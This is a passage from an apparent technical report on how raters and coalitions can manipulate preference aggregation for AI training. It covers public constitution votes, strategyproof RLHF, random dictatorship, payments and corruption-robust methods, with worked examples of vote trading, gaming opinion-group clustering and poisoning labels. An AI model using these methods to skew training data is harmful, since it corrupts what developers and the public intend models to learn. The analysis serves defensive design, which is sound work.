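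Salvador Barberà, Hugo Sonnenschein and Lin Zhou proved in 1991 that a rule able to produce every possible set of statements is strategyproof for separable preferences only if it is "voting by committees" (as restated in *Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules*, 2022). Under such a rule, each statement has its own list of groups whose approval is enough to pass it. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) gives the version for rules that treat all raters alike and adopt any set of statements that everyone wants. To be strategyproof, such a rule must give each statement a fixed quota of approvals, from one to all *n*. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't exclude these rules because it applies only to rules that accept every possible ranking.

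With *n* raters and a quota of *q* votes, a group needs *q* members to pass a statement on its own and *n* − *q* + 1 to block one. With 99 raters and a quota of 50, it needs 50 members for either. Raising the quota to 67 means a group needs 67 members to pass a statement but only 33 to block one. Arribillaga and colleagues found that, among quota rules, a simple majority on each statement gives the most protection against obvious manipulation by groups that don't know how others will vote.

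Protection against fake accounts requires different quotas. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) gives two that work for separable preferences, a single approval and unanimity. The first lets any one person insert a statement and the second lets any one person veto any statement, so a second account adds nothing. But giving each person that much power would make either quota of little use to a panel of 1,000.

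### Caps and interacting statements

A cap on the number of statements can break this protection, because approving one statement can then help keep another out. Suppose the cap is two and P is certain to pass. Q and R each have 50 approvals before the last rater votes, and ties go to R. The last rater values Q at +3, R at +1 and P at 0. If the rater honestly approves both Q and R, they tie at 51, R passes and the rater gains 1. If the rater approves only Q, it passes by 51 to 50 and the rater gains 3.

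The rater misreports only because they care more about Q than R. *An impossibility result for strongly group-strategyproof multi-winner approval-based voting* (2024) notes that choosing the *k* most approved candidates is strategyproof, with suitable tie-breaking, when voters only divide candidates into those they approve of and those they don't. A rater who is equally happy with Q or R gains nothing by dropping R. But people drafting a constitution probably care about some principles more than others.

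The 2023 exercise effectively had a cap, because the organisers stopped at 95 ideas. They chose 95 to keep the public constitution similar in length to Anthropic's, which they thought would make training more likely to succeed. The score needed to pass, 0.723, therefore depended on the votes and was not fixed in advance. A coalition could help a statement just below the cut by voting against those just above it.

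Raters can also gain by misreporting when statements interact, even without a cap. Suppose one statement tells the model to discuss any political topic and another tells it to give balanced views. A rater values having both at +2, the first alone at −3, and the second alone or neither at 0. The rater's favourite constitution includes both, so an honest ballot approves both. But if the second is certain to fail and the first is one approval short, that ballot passes the first alone, which is the rater's worst result. The rater does better by rejecting the first statement.

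*Ranking Sets of Objects* (2021) makes the general point that voting on each candidate separately works well only when preferences are separable. Some of the public's statements clearly interacted. Under one, the AI would put the common good above individual rights, and under another, it would put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support across groups to pass, but if both had passed, the model would have received contradictory instructions, which probably no participant wanted.

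### Three camps that trade votes

Coalitions can gain by misreporting even with separable preferences, fixed quotas and no cap. Suppose 300 raters form three camps of 100. Each camp values its own statement at +3 and each of the other two at −1. A statement needs 151 approvals to pass.

If everyone votes honestly, each statement gets 100 approvals and fails. If everyone approves all three, they all pass, and each camp gains 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. No single rater could have achieved this, because one extra approval would not have made any statement pass.

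This bargain is not harmful in itself, since every rater prefers its result to that of the honest vote. The coalition includes the entire pool, so it doesn't have to guess how outsiders will vote. Whether anyone should object depends on what the vote is for. If the constitution is supposed to contain only principles that most people support, the bargain defeats that purpose, because two thirds of the raters dislike each statement that passes.

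The bargain does not weaken as the camps grow, either. With 300 raters, each statement needs 51 approvals from outside its own camp, so the bargain succeeds if 26 members of each camp, 78 raters in total, approve the other two statements. It takes 753 of 3,000 raters and 75,003 of 300,000, which is still about a quarter of the pool.

Other deals among the same camps do cause harm:

| Statements that pass | Camp 1 | Camp 2 | Camp 3 |
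| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Camp 1's and camp 2's | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Camp 1's only | 3 | −1 | −1 |

Camps 1 and 2 can do better by supporting each other's statements and rejecting camp 3's. Camp 3 can then offer to support camp 1's statement if camp 1 drops camp 2's, which improves the result for both of them. But camps 2 and 3 would then prefer no statements, and together they have the votes to reject them all. Any two camps can then agree to support each other's statements again. For every result in this example, some pair of camps can do better by changing it, so any deal might collapse before the vote closes. This gives some protection against coordinated misreporting, but because the camps distrust each other rather than because the pool is large.

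Changing the quota only changes which bargains are useful. If one approval were enough, all three statements would pass with honest ratings, and the camps would not need the first deal. But if each camp valued its own statement at +1 instead of +3, passing all three would leave every camp at −1, and all three camps would gain by agreeing to withhold their approvals.

### Requiring support from every opinion group

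The organisers of the 2023 exercise scored each statement by "group-aware consensus" rather than by simple majority. This score multiplies together the estimated share of each opinion group that agrees with the statement. Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just under the 0.723 needed to pass. If support is equal in both groups, just over 85% of each must agree.

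Vote trading is much harder under this rule. If the three camps were the opinion groups, honest votes would give each statement a score of 1 × 0 × 0 = 0. If 26 members of each camp also approved the other statements, the scores would rise only to about 0.07. The deal would now need just over 85% of every camp to succeed. If everyone joined, the scores would be 1 and the deal would still work.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. Huang and colleagues chose the score partly to guard against a "tyranny of the majority", and the score does give a veto to any minority that Polis recognises as a group, but not to a minority inside a larger group. Suppose two groups have 500 members each, and the only people who oppose a statement are 50 members of one group. The score is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the statement passes easily.

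The same veto lets a small share of raters block a statement. In a pool of 1,000 with a group of 100, 28 members of that group can block a statement that everyone else supports, because they lower the group's agreement to 72%. Those 28 members are 2.8% of the pool, and the percentage stays about the same as the pool grows.

A small coalition can also change the result when a statement scores close to the cut-off. The median statement in the exercise scored 0.70, not far below the cut-off. If 140 people had voted on it, split equally between two equally supportive groups, one more "agree" in each group would have passed it. A coalition trying to reverse public opinion would have found most statements harder to change, because participants mostly agreed with one another.

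Raters can also misreport which group they belong to. Polis places participants on a two-dimensional map according to their votes, then divides the map into clusters, so a rater can move towards a group by voting as its members do. Suppose all 900 members of one group support a statement, but only 50 of the other group's 100 members do. The score is 0.5. If 81 people from the large group imitate the small one closely enough for Polis to reassign them, 131 of the small group's 181 members support the statement, and the score rises to 0.724.

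The 81 vote honestly on the statement they want to pass and falsely on the statements that divide the groups. Most of those will fail anyway, so the 81 lose little by lying about them. In practice, moving that many people would also shift the boundary between the groups, which makes the result harder to predict.

A coalition might instead vote so differently from other raters that Polis classifies it as a separate group, which gives it a veto. Even a single rater can sometimes gain by misreporting, since a vote on one statement can change the grouping and therefore another statement's score. The 1991 theorem implies this for any fixed cut-off, because the rule no longer applies a separate quota to each statement.

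### Panels with trusted members

Some designs give the final decision to a smaller panel. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) simulates 1,000 citizens who propose principles and a committee of 50 that votes on them. Developers hold 25 of the seats, and randomly chosen citizens hold the other 25. Honest members recognise a harmful proposal 85% of the time. Bad actors on the committee vote for harmful proposals 95% of the time.

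The process counted as robust if at least 90% of the adopted principles were harmless in at least 95% of runs. It met this standard with up to 55% of citizens being bad actors when they proposed harmful principles, and up to 80% when they flooded the committee with false claims that existing principles were disputed. But flooding made the queue so long that only 40% of harmless proposals made it into the constitution, averaged over all the levels tested.

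These figures depend heavily on the trusted seats, since the main tests assume that every developer acts in good faith. The voting probabilities imply that bad actors need about 22 of the 50 seats before a typical harmful proposal passes. If 25 seats are reserved for developers, bad actors must win 22 of the 25 citizen seats. If no seats are reserved, they can win any 22 of the 50. An honest draw would give them that many on average if 44% of citizens were bad actors, however many citizens were recruited.

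Beltoft and colleagues found that reserving 75% of seats for developers almost eliminated the problem, but they acknowledge that this reduces citizens' power. The simulation also gives each principle a fixed label, either harmful or not harmful. The three-camp example has no such labels, and the camps disagree only about what they want.

A panel could also choose between two complete drafts by simple majority. With only two options, no coalition can gain by misreporting its preferences. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) used a similar comparison for evaluation, asking 51 people which of two algorithm-generated constitutions they preferred. Whoever writes the drafts could still manipulate the outcome, and if an algorithm generates the drafts, so could the people whose answers it learns from.

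## Choosing a rule or a safeguard

The best-developed safeguards for preference training stop a single rater from gaining by misreporting, but none is guaranteed to stop every coalition from doing so. Protecting against coalitions requires other measures, chiefly a limit on the share of labels that any one source can supply and a voting rule that a coalition of that size cannot exploit. All of these safeguards either cost money or make the trained model reflect what raters want less accurately.

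### How much damage one rater can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studied training methods that estimate each rater's preferences separately and then combine them, usually by looking for the model that satisfies raters most on average. Each rater scores a response by a weighted sum of its features, as in the linear rewards described earlier.

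In their simplest example, rater 1 cares only about the first feature and rater 2 only about the second. Response A has half a unit of each feature. Response B has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. With honest reports, A gives each rater 0.5, for a total of 1, and B's total is 0.75, so the method picks A. If rater 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as rater 2 likes it, A's apparent total drops to 0.5, so the method picks B and rater 1 gets 0.75 instead of 0.5. A similar lie works against a method designed to help the worst-off rater.

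The damage can be far greater. Suppose 1,000 raters can each give a maximum weight of 1, and 999 of them care only about accuracy, with a weight of 1/999 each. Response A is accurate. Response B is inaccurate but has many emoji, which nobody cares about, and a trace of something the last rater likes. If the last rater claims to care about emoji with a weight of 1, that claim alone slightly outweighs the other 999 raters, and the method picks B. The liar gains only that trace, while the other raters lose almost everything they care about.

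This example depends on the honest raters having very weak preferences compared with the permitted maximum. If each of them gave accuracy a weight of 1/10, about 91 of the 1,000 raters would have to tell the same lie.

### Why strategyproofness can be so expensive

Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that a strategyproof training method with *n* raters achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/*n* of the best possible average satisfaction. That limit is 10% with ten raters and 0.1% with 1,000, so the worst case gets worse as the pool grows.

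The proof turns an election into a training problem. Each response gets its own feature, so raters can have any preferences. Every rater values their favourite at 1, their second choice at just under 1, and everything else at close to 0. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, either one rater dictates the outcome or only two fixed responses can ever win.

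If one rater dictates the method's outcome, the method does badly when that rater's favourite is everyone else's last choice and that rater's second choice is everyone else's favourite. Total satisfaction is then about 1, when nearly *n* was available. If the method only ever picks between the same two responses, there are profiles in which every rater values both at almost nothing.

Choosing by chance does not avoid the problem. In the profile that Kleine Buening and colleagues use for random methods, each rater has a different favourite, but all share the same second choice. The total is again about 1 if the method follows a randomly drawn rater, but would be nearly *n* if it picked the shared second choice.

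Real raters agree with each other much more than this, so the typical loss should be much lower. A developer can also avoid the theorem's conclusion by restricting which preferences are possible or by tolerating small gains from misreporting.

### Taking the median of raters' estimates

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that does both. They write *k* for the number of raters and *n* for the number of comparisons each one makes. Here *n* remains the number of raters, and *s* is the number of comparisons per rater. The method has five steps:

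1. Fit a separate set of feature weights to each rater's comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model.
2. Around each rater's weights, mark out the range of other weights that the comparisons do not rule out.
3. Take one set of weights from every rater's range and find the median weight on each feature. Doing this for every possible selection gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each candidate model by the least favourable of these medians.
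5. Choose the candidate with the best score.

With unlimited comparisons, each range shrinks to a point and the method becomes exactly strategyproof. The proof assumes that a model can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. The best model then has as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one. A rater who likes a feature already counts on the positive side, so exaggerating adds nothing, and pretending to dislike the feature can only hurt the rater. In the emoji example, the median weight on emoji is zero whatever the last rater claims.

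The assumption is strong for language models because features often occur together. For example, it is hard to make an answer more thorough without making it longer.

With limited data, a rater's possible gain from misreporting is at most of order √(*d*/*s*), where *d* is the number of features. This leaves out a factor for how well the rater's comparisons cover everything the model might do. The trained model's average satisfaction falls short of the best possible by at most of order

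√(*d*/*n*) + *n*√(*d*/*s*)

Adding raters shrinks the first term but increases the second. To keep the second term level when the pool doubles, each rater has to make four times as many comparisons. Under this bound, with ten features and 1,000 raters, each rater would have to make a billion comparisons to bring the second term down to 0.1. The bound is probably too pessimistic, because a median never moves further than the largest error in any one rater's estimate, which suggests that the factor of *n* is avoidable.

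The first term has a more serious problem, because it depends on the median approaching the average as raters are added, and this doesn't happen when preferences are lopsided. Suppose 600 raters like a feature with a weight of 0.1 and 400 dislike it with a weight of −1. The median is 0.1, so the model has as much of the feature as possible, although the average is −0.34. A million raters split in the same proportions would give the same result. Kleine Buening and colleagues report no experiments, so nobody knows how often this would matter in practice.

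### A median when the coalition nears half the pool

A median resists extreme reports until they make up half of the total, but it moves well before then. Here is where it falls when a coalition in a pool of 1,000 reports an extremely high weight on one feature:

| False reports | Position of the median among honest raters |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50th percentile |
| 100 | 56th percentile |
| 250 | 67th percentile |
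| 400 | 83rd percentile |
| 490 | 98th percentile |
| More than 500 | Wherever the coalition wants |

Since only the sign matters in this method, a coalition can succeed with far fewer false reports. If 60% of honest raters dislike the feature, 167 false reports out of 1,000 are enough to make the median positive. In a pool of 100,000, it takes 16,667, the same share.

These numbers apply to fake accounts or raters who follow orders. A coalition whose members all sincerely like a feature gains nothing by lying about it, because their honest reports already move the median in their favor as far as they can. Its members can still gain by conceding on features they care little about in return for support on others, as the three camps did when drafting a constitution.

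### Voting on each query

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, by Zachary Wojtowicz and colleagues, the designer takes votes on queries instead of features. A query is a prompt with two possible answers, and each rater's reported weights determine which one they would pick. The designer can combine these votes by majority, or by any other rule under which an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely to be chosen.

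No single rater can gain by misreporting, for the same reason as when each constitutional statement has a fixed quota. This result assumes that a rater's satisfaction is a sum over queries, that developers know which queries users will ask, and that a fixed set of features captures what raters care about.

Developers would not have to hold a vote each time a user asks something. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that a single trained model can give every rater the same average satisfaction as the votes would, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes.

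Groups can trade votes under a majority vote on each query, as they can under the median. The majority vote also ignores how much people care, so a large group with a mild preference always beats a small group with a strong one.

### Random dictatorship

Random dictatorship, a strategyproof rule, follows one rater drawn at random. Drawing a new rater for each query gives the same average satisfaction as drawing one for all queries, and the model then gives each answer in proportion to its support.

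This wastes some agreement. On a query that splits raters 80 to 20, always giving the majority's answer pleases 60 more people per hundred than it displeases. Following a random rater gives the minority's answer a fifth of the time, which reduces the average surplus to 36. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured the loss in total satisfaction on four sets of human choices, compared with the best possible model:

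| What people chose between | Average majority | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients waiting for a kidney | 83% | 15.7% |
| Language model responses | 80% | 26.0% |
| Recipients of surplus food | 76% | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 71% | 41.8% |

The language model data came from 2,387 people, but the food data came from only 19. The losses are moderate compared with the theoretical worst case, which has no limit. On the language model data, some people ended up worse off than if the model had picked answers at random. All of these figures were calculated on the assumption that people answered honestly, so they measure the losses the safeguard causes, not how well it works.

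Ordinary RLHF amounts to random dictatorship, and is therefore strategyproof, if raters always pick the answer they prefer, each rater supplies the same share of the labels on every query, and the training queries match what users ask. In the earlier Borda example, A's supporters gained by ranking B below C because only the top response mattered. Under these RLHF conditions, the same misreport would give them more of C, which they like least, because the model also has to choose between B and C for users. Developers who train a model to seek out the highest-scoring response are closer to the Borda example.

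Raters whose honest answers are partly random can still gain by misreporting. For example, a rater who would honestly pick the better answer 73% of the time does better by always picking it.

Random dictatorship does not always resist coordinated misreporting. Suppose two raters each value their own favourite at 1, a shared second choice at 0.9 and the other's favourite at 0. If both report honestly, each is equally likely to get 1 or 0, which averages 0.5. If both name the second choice as their favourite, each gets 0.9 for certain. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (2023) defines a random rule as group-strategyproof if, whenever a group misreports, at least one member finds the honest result at least as good at every level of their ranking. Neither rater does here, so random dictatorship is not group-strategyproof.

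With 1,000 raters who have different favourites but the same second choice, honest reporting is worth 0.001 to each rater and coordination is worth 0.9. Strategyproofness therefore leaves these raters with a much worse outcome. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (2022) describes the inability to compromise as the main disadvantage of random dictatorships, and the coalition in this example simply restores the compromise that the rule prevents.

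One advantage of random dictatorship is that a hostile coalition with 1% of the pool controls only 1% of the draws, however many raters there are, and cannot affect the rest. But the coalition is guaranteed that 1%, so if it wants the model to answer dangerous questions, it gets its way in about one draw in a hundred, whereas a majority vote on each query would give it nothing.

Some variants reduce the randomness. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) describes one that elects a response outright if nearly everyone ranks it first, say 95 raters out of 100, and otherwise picks the favourite of a randomly drawn rater. It is strategyproof only if raters like their favourite much more than their second choice. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no version for raters with tied preferences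 is both strategyproof and efficient. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes a method that represents opinion groups in proportion to their size and limits what a group can gain by misreporting, without eliminating it.

### Paying for honesty

Payments can make honesty worthwhile without giving up the best average result. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers several groups that share one model, such as departments of a company. Each group reports its size and a reward model. Without payments, groups can usually gain by understating how much they value the responses they like least. To prevent this, each group pays the amount by which its presence makes the others worse off.

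In a simplified example that leaves out the training details, the model can be either formal or casual. Group 1 values formal at 6, while groups 2 and 3 value casual at 4 and 1. Formal wins 6 to 5, and group 1 pays 5. If group 2 falsely claims a value of 10, casual wins, but group 2 has to pay 5 for an outcome it values at only 4.

If groups 2 and 3 both claim 10, casual wins by 20 to 6. Neither group pays anything, because casual would still have won with only the other group's claim. The guarantee therefore covers a coalition that joins as a single group, but not one that presents itself as two.

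Sun and colleagues tested the scheme on Llama-2 7B, an older open model, with two simulated groups. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted humour. Exaggerating benefited a group only when the payments were left out. Calculating the payments exactly takes one extra training run per group, although saved intermediate models or shorter runs can approximate them.

Developers pay annotators, so charging them makes little sense. Peer prediction pays raters according to how their answers relate to other raters' answers. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) presents a version for questions with two possible answers. Under this version, honesty gives a rater at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of pay as any other strategy. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train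 language models, but its theorems cover only one deceiver at a time, and it leaves collusion as an open problem. Raters who agree on the same false answers can also match one another very well. Even a perfect payment scheme fails if a rater cares more about the model's behaviour than about the pay.

### Training that tolerates false labels

Another approach is to accept that some labels are false and limit the harm they do. Its guarantees are about the trained model, not raters' incentives, so they hold whether the false labels come from one rater or a coalition.

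*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that an attacker can rewrite a share ε of the data, and reports that earlier RLHF methods keep the resulting error to order √ε. Cutting that share from 4% to 1% only halves the bound, and adding raters does not reduce the bound if the share stays the same.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, assume that at most *C* of *K* comparisons have false labels. If other parameters are ignored, the total loss during training is at most of order √*K* + *C*, where the first term is the loss from learning from ordinary noisy answers. By this bound, a coalition that supplies fewer than about √*K* labels adds no more loss than the noise does, while one that supplies a fixed share of the labels eventually adds more as *K* grows. Xia's theorem also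 has a square-root threshold, but it concerns the chance of changing a winner.

Many other methods address random mistakes rather than coordinated misreporting. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proves that training on flipped labels can lead to the same model as training on clean ones, provided that developers correctly model how labels get flipped. But suppose 60% of raters prefer A, and a coalition of them, making up 10% of all raters, reports B instead. The labels then split 50 to 50, and a correction for random flips in both directions at a 10% rate would leave that split unchanged.

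*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a general choice between assuming a noise pattern that may be unrealistic and hedging against the worst case, which can make training too cautious. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) found little earlier work on attacks on data that developers have already collected. It proposes methods that withstand a limited number of flipped labels, but the developer still has to guess that number.

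Deleting suspicious labels is riskier because any screening for unusual answers could also remove an honest minority's labels. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa et al., 2025) introduces a method for detecting mislabelled comparisons that carries this risk, although removing the comparisons it detected from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data improved the trained models.

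### Limiting each source's share

A coalition's influence depends heavily on its share of the labels, so the most direct safeguard is to limit that share. A developer could allow no contractor, region or recruitment channel to supply more than, say, 5% of the labels. The limit has to apply to each topic, not only to the whole pool.

Random assignment is a simple way to get much of this protection. In the earlier example, 20 coordinated raters in a pool of 10,000 supplied 20 of the 50 labels about one country's politics. If each of those labels goes to a randomly chosen rater instead, the coalition supplies 0.1 labels on average and has only about a 10% chance of supplying any. However, some topics need specialists, who are few and may know each other.

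How low the limit should be depends on the rule. In the earlier Borda example with moderately agreed raters, changing the winner took 15% of the pool with four responses but less than 4% with ten. A 5% limit would prevent any one source from changing the winner in the first case but not in the second. It would also not restrict a political movement whose members join through many channels.

Checking raters' quality does not reliably stop coordinated misreporting. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users answers from two models, one known to be better, and giving more weight to users who prefer the better model's answers. Coalition members can pass this check by answering honestly on everything except their target.

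### Whether to change the voting rule

Instant-runoff voting has the best record against coalitions, in theory and in Durand's tests on film ratings and elections. Its best-known defect is that extra support can make a response lose. Suppose 39 raters rank three responses A, B, C, another 35 rank them B, C, A, and 26 rank them C, A, B. The rule removes C, which has the fewest first places, and A beats B 65 to 35. If ten of the B, C, A raters move A to first place, A has 49 first places, C has 26 and B has 25. The rule now removes B, and C beats A 51 to 49. Those ten raters actually prefer C to A, so they could misreport their rankings on purpose to get this result.

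The rule needs full rankings and produces only a winner, so it suits a public vote on a few drafts better than training a reward model.

Majority labels are easier to add to existing training, but they discard the size of each majority. If the labels form a cycle, the fitted scores depend on which comparisons developers collected, as *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out.

The greatest expense is paying for more raters per comparison. Suppose 70% of honest raters prefer the better of two responses, and a coalition that supplies 20% of the labels always picks the other one. The better response then gets 56% of the labels on average. With five raters per comparison, it wins the majority vote 61% of the time, down from 84% without the coalition. With 101 raters, it wins about 89% of the time, but each comparison costs about 20 times as much.

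For most reward-model training, this expense is hard to justify if developers already limit each source to a few per cent of the labels. In the earlier example with three nearly tied responses, a coalition of 1% shifted the fitted score gap by only about 0.013. Changing the rule makes more sense when choosing a single winner has lasting effects, such as when an organisation adopts one of several principles.

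### Matching the safeguard to the coalition

| Likely coalition | Safeguard to try first | What it achieves | Cost or remaining gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One rater | Majority vote on each query, or median of raters' estimates | Little or no gain from lying, if the assumptions hold | Ignores strength of preference; needs many comparisons per rater |
| A group of fixed size | More raters on the same topics, assigned at random | The group's influence shrinks as the pool grows | More labels to pay for; weak where specialists are few |
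| One contractor's staff | Limit on each source's share of every topic | Influence stays below a known level | May exclude honest raters from large sources |
| A movement that grows with the pool | Instant-runoff voting for a short list; majority labels for training | Can protect the top response if honest raters agree enough | Full rankings, or many raters per comparison |
| Bought or fake accounts | Identity checks, then training that tolerates false labels | Bounded error for an assumed false share | No guarantee if the true share is higher |
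| Groups that trade votes | Required support from every opinion group | A trade needs far more members of each group | Gives small groups a veto |
| Copies of one AI model | Treating all copies as a single source | One operator cannot multiply its influence | Discards most of the cheap labels |
| Someone who can alter stored labels | Separate copies of the original answers | Developers can detect and undo changes | Does not catch answers that were false from the start |
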